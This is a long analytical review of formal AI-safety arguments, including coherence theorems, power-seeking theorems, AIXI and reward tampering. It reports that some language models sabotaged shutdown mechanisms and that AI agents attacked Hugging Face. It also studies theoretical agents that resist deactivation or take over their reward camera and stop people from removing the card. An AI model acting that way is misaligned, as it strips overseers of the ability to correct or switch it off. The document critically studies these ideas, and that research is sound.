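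These tricks work because the utility function is about whole histories, and no history happens twice. The theorem is more informative if utility can depend only on how things end up. A trader that likes money, and cares only about what it owns at the end, has clearly made a mistake if it ends up with A and £3 less. But the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI to care only about how things end up. Shah did think people were likely to build systems that pursue goals, but he based this on facts about people and how they build AI, which need a separate argument.

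Defenders of the coherence argument reply that developers grade AI agents on results, so training will discourage a strategy that loses money by trading in circles, even if somebody could invent a utility function that favours such trades. They add that an arbitrary utility function over histories would take an impossible amount of memory to store, whereas one over outcomes can be short. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) similarly replies to Shah that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they strictly permit. For example, a trader that dislikes losing money and notices that it is trading in a cycle could become consistent by dropping one of its three preferences, or by deciding that it enjoys the trades. Only dropping a preference would stop the losses, so we should expect the trader to do that.

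These are good replies, but they rely mainly on claims about training, which people can test by experiment. The theorem contributes much less. It describes how an agent that already cares about outcomes should deal with risk, but it doesn't specify which outcomes the agent cares about, and these could be very narrow. Chess programs plan for checkmate far better than people do, but critics note that nobody has seen one try to shut down other programs on the computer to free memory for its search.

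### Agents that cannot compare everything

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the first step of the argument. He examined the theorems that AI safety researchers had cited and found that none of them states it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do cover dominated strategies, in the form of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that an undominated policy maximises expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

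Thornley mainly criticized the completeness assumption. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she may still prefer neither, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Picking one because she has to doesn't show that she is indifferent.

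A money pump can exploit agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose such an agent can keep an egg and a dollar, or give them up for a choice between an album and the egg alone. It doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so it might give them up. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it might then choose the egg. It would then have lost a dollar for nothing, even though it knew all the offers in advance.

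But an agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it gave up the egg and the dollar, it cannot then take the egg alone, so it takes the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can plan ahead. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only if Y is worse than X and Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X. The agent would have known that both later options were worse than X, so it would not have turned X down.

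This objection is compatible with Shah's because the two count outcomes differently. Shah says that every agent can be represented as a maximiser, and Thornley says that agents with gaps cannot. For Thornley, the album is the same outcome however the agent came to choose it. In Shah's construction, an album chosen after turning down an egg is a different outcome from an album chosen immediately, so we can always find utilities that fit what the agent did. A defender of the coherence argument therefore has to specify what counts as an outcome. The conclusion is trivial if outcomes can be whole histories, and it may be false if they can't.

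Some readers thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* preferred a looser definition, which would cover any theorem showing that an agent that avoids hurting itself in a particular way has a matching kind of consistency. Another thought Thornley needed a stronger argument against completeness and against other ways of showing that an agent could lose. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* complained that people who know only the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem misunderstand the debate. The essay never mentions that theorem, and the reviewer didn't think it was the main coherence theorem.

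The looser definition is reasonable, but it doesn't support the first step, which requires a particular kind of consistency. Thornley shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid this kind of loss, but he doesn't show that AI systems will have such gaps or follow his rule. An agent that forgets which options it has turned down could still lose its dollar.

### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

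The second step is the claim that advanced systems will not choose dominated strategies. *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's predictions, had already objected that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. Bales develops this objection by asking what a system would gain and lose by satisfying the axioms.

An agent may gain little by satisfying the axioms. It loses money to a money pump only if somebody knows about its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Satisfying the axioms also does not protect it from the usual ways of taking advantage of someone, such as lies, threats and better information about the stock market.

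The downsides are more certain. Developers could spend the same effort on making the system better at something else. Calculating expected utilities exactly is also far too slow if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. Levine also considers the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of this model of agents.

Bales also observes that some successful organisations have cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board and vote on three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies face strong competition but still use majority votes, so either the cycles do little harm or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

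A defender could reply that the cycles can do real harm when someone else controls the choices. If a chairman who wants X holds the vote between Y and Z first, Y wins and then loses to X. He could get either of the other plans by changing the order. Still, companies evidently prefer to live with this risk than to give up voting.

Bales also denies that anyone has a proper money pump for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a one in a million chance of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one in a billion chance. These payments may be unwise, but they aren't a guaranteed loss, because the disaster could happen.

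He concludes that the argument fails but that a weaker version may survive. Pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, especially where other people are likely to exploit them. To predict much from this, we would also need to know something about what the systems want. This seems to me a correct reading of the arguments so far only if "push" implies nothing about how far the systems will move.

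### Tests on language models

Researchers can now measure how consistent real systems' preferences are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation, so that choices between outcomes with similar utilities can go either way.

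More capable language models fitted this description better. In the largest ones, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if a coin toss had decided each pair. The utility of a lottery was also close to the average utility of its outcomes, as the theorem requires. On open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility about 60% of the time, so their stated preferences only partly predicted their other answers.

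In Thornley's example, a model forced to choose between the egg and the album will pick one, and the experimenter cannot tell a preferential gap from indifference without adding the dollar and asking again. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries much more than lives in others. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that such results depended heavily on whether the model could give a neutral answer. The forced-choice experiments are good evidence that larger models choose more consistently, but weaker evidence that they have complete preferences or act on them.

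In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of consistency: whether a model makes the same mistake each time. They divided a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has an average squared error of 9, but all of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence".

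The researchers found that incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but were less coherent in several harder settings. They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This counts against the idea that more capable systems automatically become more coherent, but incoherence here is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. For example, if a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. Mistakes on set tasks may also be weak evidence of how persistently a system pursues a goal once it has one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were persistent enough to break in.

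### Deriving a world model from performance

Newer theorems start from how well an agent performs and assume nothing about money pumps. The first is the 2024 theorem behind Levine's example of the two drugs. Richens and Everitt, who proved it, measure performance by regret, the difference in expected utility between what the agent does and the best it could have done. If the agent's regret stays below some small amount δ after every change the experimenter makes, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The error in this model is at most roughly proportional to δ, and if the agent has no regret, the model is exact.

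A thermostat keeps a room warm without any model of how heating works. But if somebody connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would have to adjust its behavior to what each device does.

The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment variables the agent's score depends on, so it leaves out plans in which one action prepares for another. Richens, Everitt and David Abel removed this restriction in 2025. They proved that if an agent can pursue many goals, each with several steps, its policy determines the probabilities of what will happen after each action.

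Suppose a lever works 70% of the time, and an agent that knows this will pull it 100 times. We ask the agent to choose between making the lever work more than *k* times and making it work at most *k* times. A good agent chooses the first goal when *k* is small and the second when *k* is large, and it switches when *k* is about 70. We can therefore estimate the probability from its choices. Levine reports that, even for agents that usually fail, the error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for goals with *n* steps, so making the goals four times as long halves the error.

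These theorems avoid some problems with coherence arguments, because people can measure performance and don't need to assume that an agent's preferences are complete. But they assume the experimenter already knows the goal, so they don't show which goals an AI system will have. They also require good performance across a large family of changes or goals, and nobody seems to have shown that a deployed language model meets that condition.

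The theorems also do not show that the agent has anything like a map inside it. Levine says that the agent's behaviour implies the model, and that the 2024 theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents it. For example, a printed table could list the right drug for every change the experimenter could make. The table would have no regret, and we could calculate a causal model from its entries, but it would contain only a list of drugs.

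No real system has room for such a table, so a system that performs this well probably stores something more compact. This argument about memory is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. Researchers would have to look inside a particular network to find out what it stores. For example, they could search for activity that seems to represent how well a drug works, change it, and see whether the network switches drugs at the new threshold.

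## Theorems about power-seeking

The coherence theorems do not specify what goals an AI system has, even if it maximises expected utility. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after somebody switches it off, so either goal gives it a reason to stay on. Sceptics such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell suspected that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. Examples could not settle the matter, because one can just as easily imagine a robot whose goal is to be switched off. Defenders of the claim needed to define "most goals" and then prove a result about them.

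Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an early attempt at a power-seeking theorem in 2015, which Thorstad (2024) describes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. They imagined a universe divided into regions, and a superintelligent agent that moves resources between them to maximise their total value. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if the resources would produce more value elsewhere. This is alarming if the agent is indifferent to a region where people live, but the model gives no reason to expect such indifference.

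### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved more general results about Markov decision processes. A small example illustrates most of the idea. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or continue, which lets it choose between two other final states, A and B. The three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, but we don't know which state has which reward, so there are six possible assignments.

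| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Continue to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Continue to B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Continue to A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Continue to B |

Continuing is optimal in four of the six cases. It also gives the agent more power, which Turner and colleagues define as the average value an agent could attain across many possible goals. An agent that has shut down gets 2 on average. An agent that has continued gets the better of A and B, which is 3 in four cases and 2 in the other two, so it averages about 2.67.

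Their general definition of the power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent can get starting from *s*, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front converts the total to roughly a reward per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

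To define "most", Turner and colleagues take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action "tends to be optimal" if, whichever reward function one starts from, it is optimal under at least as many of these versions as the alternative is.

They then prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the larger part contains a copy of the smaller one. That is, swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do in the smaller part into something it could do in the larger part. Going to the larger part then tends to be optimal at every discount factor.

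The proof works by swapping rewards. In the small case, shutting down is best in two of the six orderings. In either one, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for A or B makes continuing best, so the two orderings produce four different orderings that favour continuing. If continuing led to a choice of nine final states instead of two, it would be optimal in nine-tenths of the orderings.

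Another result applies to agents that maximize only their average reward over the very long run. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular final state, and shutdown is usually a single final state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

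### When the theorems apply

The theorems assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, always knows the current state, and acts in a world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks don't meet these assumptions, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, though for the 2021 results they only hoped so.

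The requirement that one part of the environment contain an exact copy of the other is also hard to meet, especially if the environment is random in irregular ways. Randomness can remove the tendency altogether. Suppose that in the small case a coin toss, rather than the agent, decides whether continuing leads to A or B. Continuing is then worth the average of the two rewards, which is better than shutting down in two orderings, worse in two and equal in two. The agent could still end up in more states by continuing, but it has no more control over which one it reaches.

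Reversible actions make little difference to an agent's power. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the power of the two states differs by at most 0.01. The theorems are therefore mostly about decisions that an agent can't reverse.

A robot can idle in the middle of a room forever, so this cycle counts as one of the places it could end up. The long-run result implies that the robot tends not to stay there, but it may pass through. Shutdown differs only in that an agent can't leave it, so an agent can avoid staying there only by never entering.

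An agent also doesn't always head for the most powerful state it can reach. Turner came close to suggesting that it does when he first presented the work. After Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the problem, he conceded that his theorem was less suggestive than he had thought and softened his wording. In Shah's example, a school leaver can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career and still lets her go to college afterwards. Trade school gives her more power because it keeps all three careers open. But if every ordering of the careers is equally likely, her favourite needs only college two times out of three, and trade school would then be a detour. The published paper includes an example with the same structure.

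### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues in his June 2026 paper that none of this supports the conclusion that people usually want to draw. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Some means, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

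Only the last of these would make power-seeking an existential threat, and it is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals doesn't pursue one of them regardless of the others. To expect a catastrophe, we would need a reason to think that an AI system will care so little about the consequences that it will accept disempowering humanity to achieve its goals.

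He calls his first objection to Turner and colleagues "premise shifting". Their theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which the usual argument for catastrophe uses to explain why we couldn't simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over. Shutdown avoidance doesn't show that the machine would try. Their definition of power doesn't show this either, because an agent that wants to save the whales would also like to be in a good position to do so. The argument needs other premises too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defends three claims: many goals create incentives to seek power, training would reinforce such goals, and misaligned systems could gain control of the main levers of power. A theorem about optimal policies supports at most the first of these.

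The objection seems correct, but a machine that resisted being switched off would be a serious problem even if it had no wish to rule anybody, because people also rely on the off switch for ordinary faults.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine what a rational agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. It finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. The second matches Bostrom's prediction. As Thorstad reports, Gallow doesn't think the third is a bias towards disempowering people. There are two objections to the argument that an agent would take control because people might use their resources to take its options away. A world without people to deal with may offer fewer options, and wanting to have options is different from wanting to make it as certain as possible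 that they remain.

### Why the count may not predict anything

Thorstad's second objection is that any threat the theorem identifies would be easy to remove. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem entering Dreamland tends to be optimal.

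A defender can accept this, but then we could prevent the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. The defender can instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, and would value them about equally. That is surely the better answer, but it abandons the method of counting states. The small case has the same problem. Suppose the robot can shut down with its arm raised, lowered or folded, and we record these as three states. There are now five final states, and continuing is optimal in only two-fifths of the orderings, although nothing important about the robot has changed. Somebody has to decide which differences between states should count, and this depends on what agents are likely to care about, which the theorem was supposed to let us ignore.

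His last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. An agent whose values favour shutting down will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour staying on. The number of rearrangements that favour staying on matters only if the agent could easily have had those other values. Thorstad considers his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If we add the options of blackmailing and murdering her, three-quarters of the rearrangements favour a crime, but listing more crimes does not make him more likely to commit one. He did not acquire his values during his upbringing by having them shuffled, and he thinks that an AI system with a reasonable capacity to learn values, trained in reasonably well-chosen environments,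 wouldn't either.

The table gives a two-thirds chance of continuing only if all six orderings are equally likely. If training produces an ordering that favours shutdown nine times out of ten, the same table gives a 10% chance of continuing. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They replied that it may be hard to specify one that gives no incentive to seek power. That may be true, but it is a claim about the difficulty of engineering, which the theorem does not establish.

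In the 2024 paper, Thorstad makes a related complaint, which he calls the "wise fool" problem. He says that people who worry about power-seeking imagine an agent intelligent enough to defeat humanity, but model it as a simple reward-maximiser that cannot consider moral reasons against doing so. In the 2026 paper he gives an example from Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to find a quick cure for cancer gives everybody tumours so that it can run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal, since a system can say that an action is wrong and still take it.

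### Agents that learn

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that agents are optimal, noting that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They assumed instead that the agent's decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that whenever its settings lead to one kind of outcome, someone can rearrange them to produce another kind.

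In their version of Pac-Man, the possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility is retargetable, because swapping the utilities of death and the cherry changes its choice. An agent that takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1 is also retargetable. An agent that dies whatever its settings is not retargetable. If each setting that leads to death has *n* rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two of these rearrangements are the same, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The proof uses the same kind of counting as before, but it no longer depends on how the agent makes its decisions.

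Turner and Tadepalli also considered a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. A weak learning algorithm called DQN doesn't leave the room under any of the reward functions they considered, so changing the rewards doesn't retarget it. An algorithm that explores well could learn to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword in another, depending on which is worth more. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

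This answers the objection that no real agent is optimal, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection to counting. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and if they can easily point a training method at any outcome, they can point it at a harmless one. The paper accepts that its results may not be worrying if the system is aligned, and don't apply if the system isn't retargetable.

By this time Turner had also become more careful about interpreting reward functions. The 2022 paper cautions that describing a trained agent's goals by a reward function is imprecise, and cites his separate argument that a trained network need not pursue its training reward. If that argument is right, people who used his earlier theorem to predict how trained systems would behave were missing a step in their reasoning.

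Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to supply part of that step. They assume that the agent learns some goal in training and that its behaviour in training was optimal for that goal. Usually many goals fit the same behaviour. For example, an agent trained on levels of the game CoinRun that always had the coin at the end might have learned the goal of getting the coin or the goal of reaching the end. Only a level with the coin elsewhere would reveal which.

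The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else but can't return to any state it saw in training. Its behaviour in training gives no information about how it values the new states, so a goal that fits that behaviour still fits if the rewards of these states are rearranged. If the agent could keep returning to any of *n* new states, then under further assumptions it avoids shutdown for *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit. With nine such states, that is 90%.

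In this model, an agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. If γ is 0.9, moving to a state and staying there is worth ten times as much as visiting it once, so the agent may not prefer shutdown even when its reward is fairly high. This also depends on the assumption that no reward is negative, because repeating a negative reward would make staying on worse.

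The result is an improvement because it takes account of what the agent did in training. But Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to select any of the compatible goals, which is one of the assumptions they would like others to relax. Thorstad's objection applies directly to this assumption, since training may strongly favour some of these goals, perhaps because they are simpler or closer to things the agent has already learned. In that case, researchers would have to study how networks generalise before they could estimate the probability of shutdown avoidance.

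### A more general defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what he considers the "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence. He replaces the Markov decision process with ordinary decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices and reaches an outcome. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts the usual arguments that advanced systems must do so. The agent's goals are random in a weak sense: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent among all outcomes.

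For Tarsney, an agent's power is the range of lotteries over outcomes that it could bring about. He proves three main things about a choice between two options:

- If one option offers everything that the other does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose it.
- If it extends the range in every direction, as a general-purpose resource such as money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.
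- If it offers a larger range only after we relabel the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not necessarily more likely.

Survival fits the first case fairly well. A surviving agent can usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, so it loses no options by surviving. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it.

An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose its present position is worth 0.7 to it, a more powerful one is worth 0.8, and a failed attempt is worth 0. It should try if the chance of failure is below 12.5%.

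Gallow warned that power defined as the ability to achieve one's ends is trivially useful and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative, since they describe what an agent would choose even if we don't know its goals. He accepts that they rarely apply exactly, because nearly every real choice closes off something, so neither option includes the other. He also proves that no measure of power that works for random goals can rank every pair of options. For example, without knowing what an agent wants, we may be unable to say whether it would rather have money or influence over a government.

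He thinks the theory predicts more in the case that worries people most, when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because someone who can bring about almost anything gives up almost nothing. But this depends on what counts as an outcome, as the coherence theorems did. If Thorstad robs the bank, he can no longer be rich without having robbed anyone. Similarly, an agent that cares how it got its power would lose something by seizing it, however much it could do afterwards.

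In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving argues that convergence follows from planning itself. A system planning a week-long experiment has to consider what could stop it from finishing, and being switched off is an obvious possibility. This argument is better than counting reward functions because it applies to whatever goal the system actually has. However, it only gives the system a reason to stay on until the experiment is over, unless the system has something else to do. A planner can also notice that staying on would be useful without being willing to deceive or harm anybody for it, so Thorstad's gap between useful and catastrophic remains.

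### Tests of shutdown avoidance

Researchers can now study the behaviour directly in language models. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models had sabotaged mechanisms meant to shut them down. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a paper on alignment, treats this as a real-world confirmation of instrumental convergence.

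Observed cases of models interfering with shutdown support the conclusion that some AI systems avoid being shut down, and they make it harder to dismiss that worry as a projection of human instincts. The theorem doesn't depend on this evidence, because it is a mathematical result and would be true even if every model complied with shutdown. The cases also don't show that the models acted for the reason the theorem suggests. A model might interfere with a shutdown because it inferred that it couldn't otherwise finish its task, because training rewarded it for getting past obstacles, or because its training data included many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

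Experiments could help separate these explanations. A researcher could give a model either one unfinished task or ten, and see whether it resists shutdown more when it has more tasks left. She could also announce the shutdown after the last task is complete. A model that still interferes then is probably acting from habit or imitation, since it has no plan left to protect. If a model resists only when it has work left, and does so across many kinds of work, that would be much better evidence for instrumental convergence. It would fit Irving's argument from planning at least as well as it fits Turner's count of reward functions.

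## The reward-maximising agent and imperfect reward measures

The power-seeking theorems are about agents whose goals we don't know. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, simply tries to get as much reward as possible. But its reward is a signal from outside, and anyone who uses such an agent has to make that signal represent something they care about. Several formal arguments in AI safety are about what happens when the signal doesn't match what it is supposed to represent.

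### How AIXI chooses its actions

Demski and Garrabrant explain that AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Unlike in a Markov decision process, the observation and reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

As described earlier, AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it sees, gives shorter ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. If it has taken actions *a*, the probability it gives to a series of observations and rewards *e* is

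ξ(*e* | *a*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|),

where |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with *e* when its input is *a*.

Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers, and only two programs fit everything it has observed. They are 10 and 12 bits long, so the shorter one gets four times the weight, or a probability of 80%. In both programs the left lever always gives a reward of 0.3. The right lever always gives 0 in the shorter program and 1 in the longer one. With one pull left, AIXI chooses the left lever, because the right one gives only 0.2 on average. With ten pulls left, it tries the right lever first. It then has a 20% chance of collecting 10 in total, and otherwise it switches to the left lever and collects 2.7 from the remaining nine pulls, for an average of 4.16. Staying with the left lever would give 3. AIXI therefore explores without anybody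 telling it to, but only when it expects exploration to increase its total reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can determine which programs belong in the sum. A program that has run for a million steps without producing any output may produce the right output on the next step or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. A computer could run more programs for longer, and its estimate of ξ would rise towards the true value, but it could never determine how close the estimate was. Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, though a length limit of 100 bits still leaves more than 10³⁰ programs.

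### The choice of prior

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because any general-purpose language can be translated into any other by a fixed program, so changing the language changes the total number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. An unlucky choice of language gives it a bad prior, meaning bad initial probabilities, and it may never recover.

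Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as AIXI follows a particular policy, but gives no further reward once AIXI departs from it. Suppose AIXI assigns 99% probability to the right lever ending all rewards, and divides the remaining 1% between the two earlier programs. With ten pulls left, trying the right lever is now worth about 0.04, while the left lever is still worth 3. AIXI never pulls the right lever, however many pulls remain. The 99% probability also never falls, because all three worlds look the same as long as AIXI pulls the left lever.

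Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer could follow, some prior makes AIXI follow it as long as the expected reward stays above a chosen threshold, however small. For example, with such a prior, an AIXI rewarded for each correctly predicted bit could get only one in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. For some choices of the language used to measure simplicity, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

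Leike and Hutter agree that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a language to translate easily into an ordinary one and back would still leave somebody to decide which language was ordinary, and it would be a weak safeguard. If the threshold is 1% of the maximum reward, a dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary program. The translation in the other direction has to include the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is short.

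According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually behave optimally in any computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a prior that stops AIXI*tl* from acting at all. The 2025 paper describes a partial remedy, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts on it for a while, so it sometimes tries things that its best guess advises against. Safety researchers may not want more exploration, though. Leike and Hutter point out that one agent designed to overcome any prior has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

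From these results, Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining optimality property that was both non-trivial and independent of the choice of language. They could reach this conclusion by proof, without experiments, because AIXI was defined exactly enough.

### Intervening in the reward

Safety researchers mainly used models like AIXI to argue that a very capable agent would take control of its own reward. The fullest version of this argument is in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer sends it to the agent as a reward. Everything in the agent's past fits two explanations of its rewards: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees.

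The agent can test whether its reward depends on the box or the camera by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward depends on the box, the agent loses very little by testing. If it depends on the camera, the agent has found a way to get the maximum reward for ever. The reasoning is the same as with the right-hand lever. People can't prevent this by explaining that they meant the box, because they can only teach the agent through rewards, and the rewards always match what the camera sees. Once the card works, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from removing it.

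The argument needs roughly six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally and understands what it could gain from a test.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the explanation that people intended.
- The test is cheap whichever explanation is true.
- An agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way to intervene, unless some theoretical argument rules it out.
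- An advanced agent would probably beat people who tried to stop it.

Cohen and Hutter wrote in an article published by The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about bias. Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that, under some prior, AIXI would expect so little reward from touching the camera that it would never do so, provided its ordinary rewards stayed above the threshold. So it can't be proved that every reward-maximiser intervenes. This is little comfort to an engineer, however, because writing such a prior requires an exact description of a policy that never tampers with anything.

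Other theorists have asked which designs would remove the incentive. Suppose an agent contains its own reward function and uses the present version to judge every plan. It then has no special reason to rewrite the function, because the present version doesn't give points for having a version that gives higher scores later. Such an agent might still feed its reward function false information, as with the card, which requires a different remedy. Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions, including short-sighted agents, agents that imitate people and agents that avoid risk, and have serious concerns about each.

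### Whether reward becomes a goal

Alex Turner, the lead author of the original power-seeking theorems, attacked a more basic assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. AIXI predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the most. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use reward differently. In one of the simplest, the network takes action *a* in situation *s*, and the algorithm then changes each adjustable number θ in the network by

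Δθ = η × *R* × ∂ log π(*a* | *s*)/∂θ.

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave the action, *R* is the reward and η is a small constant. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and *R* determines how far to go in that direction. The network may never receive *R* as an input.

In Turner's example, someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led it to do so, which are probably about rubbish and bins. The AI may later work out what the button does. It could then seize the button, but nothing in its training has made it want to. Similarly, most people know that heroin is pleasurable and still don't want to become addicted to it.

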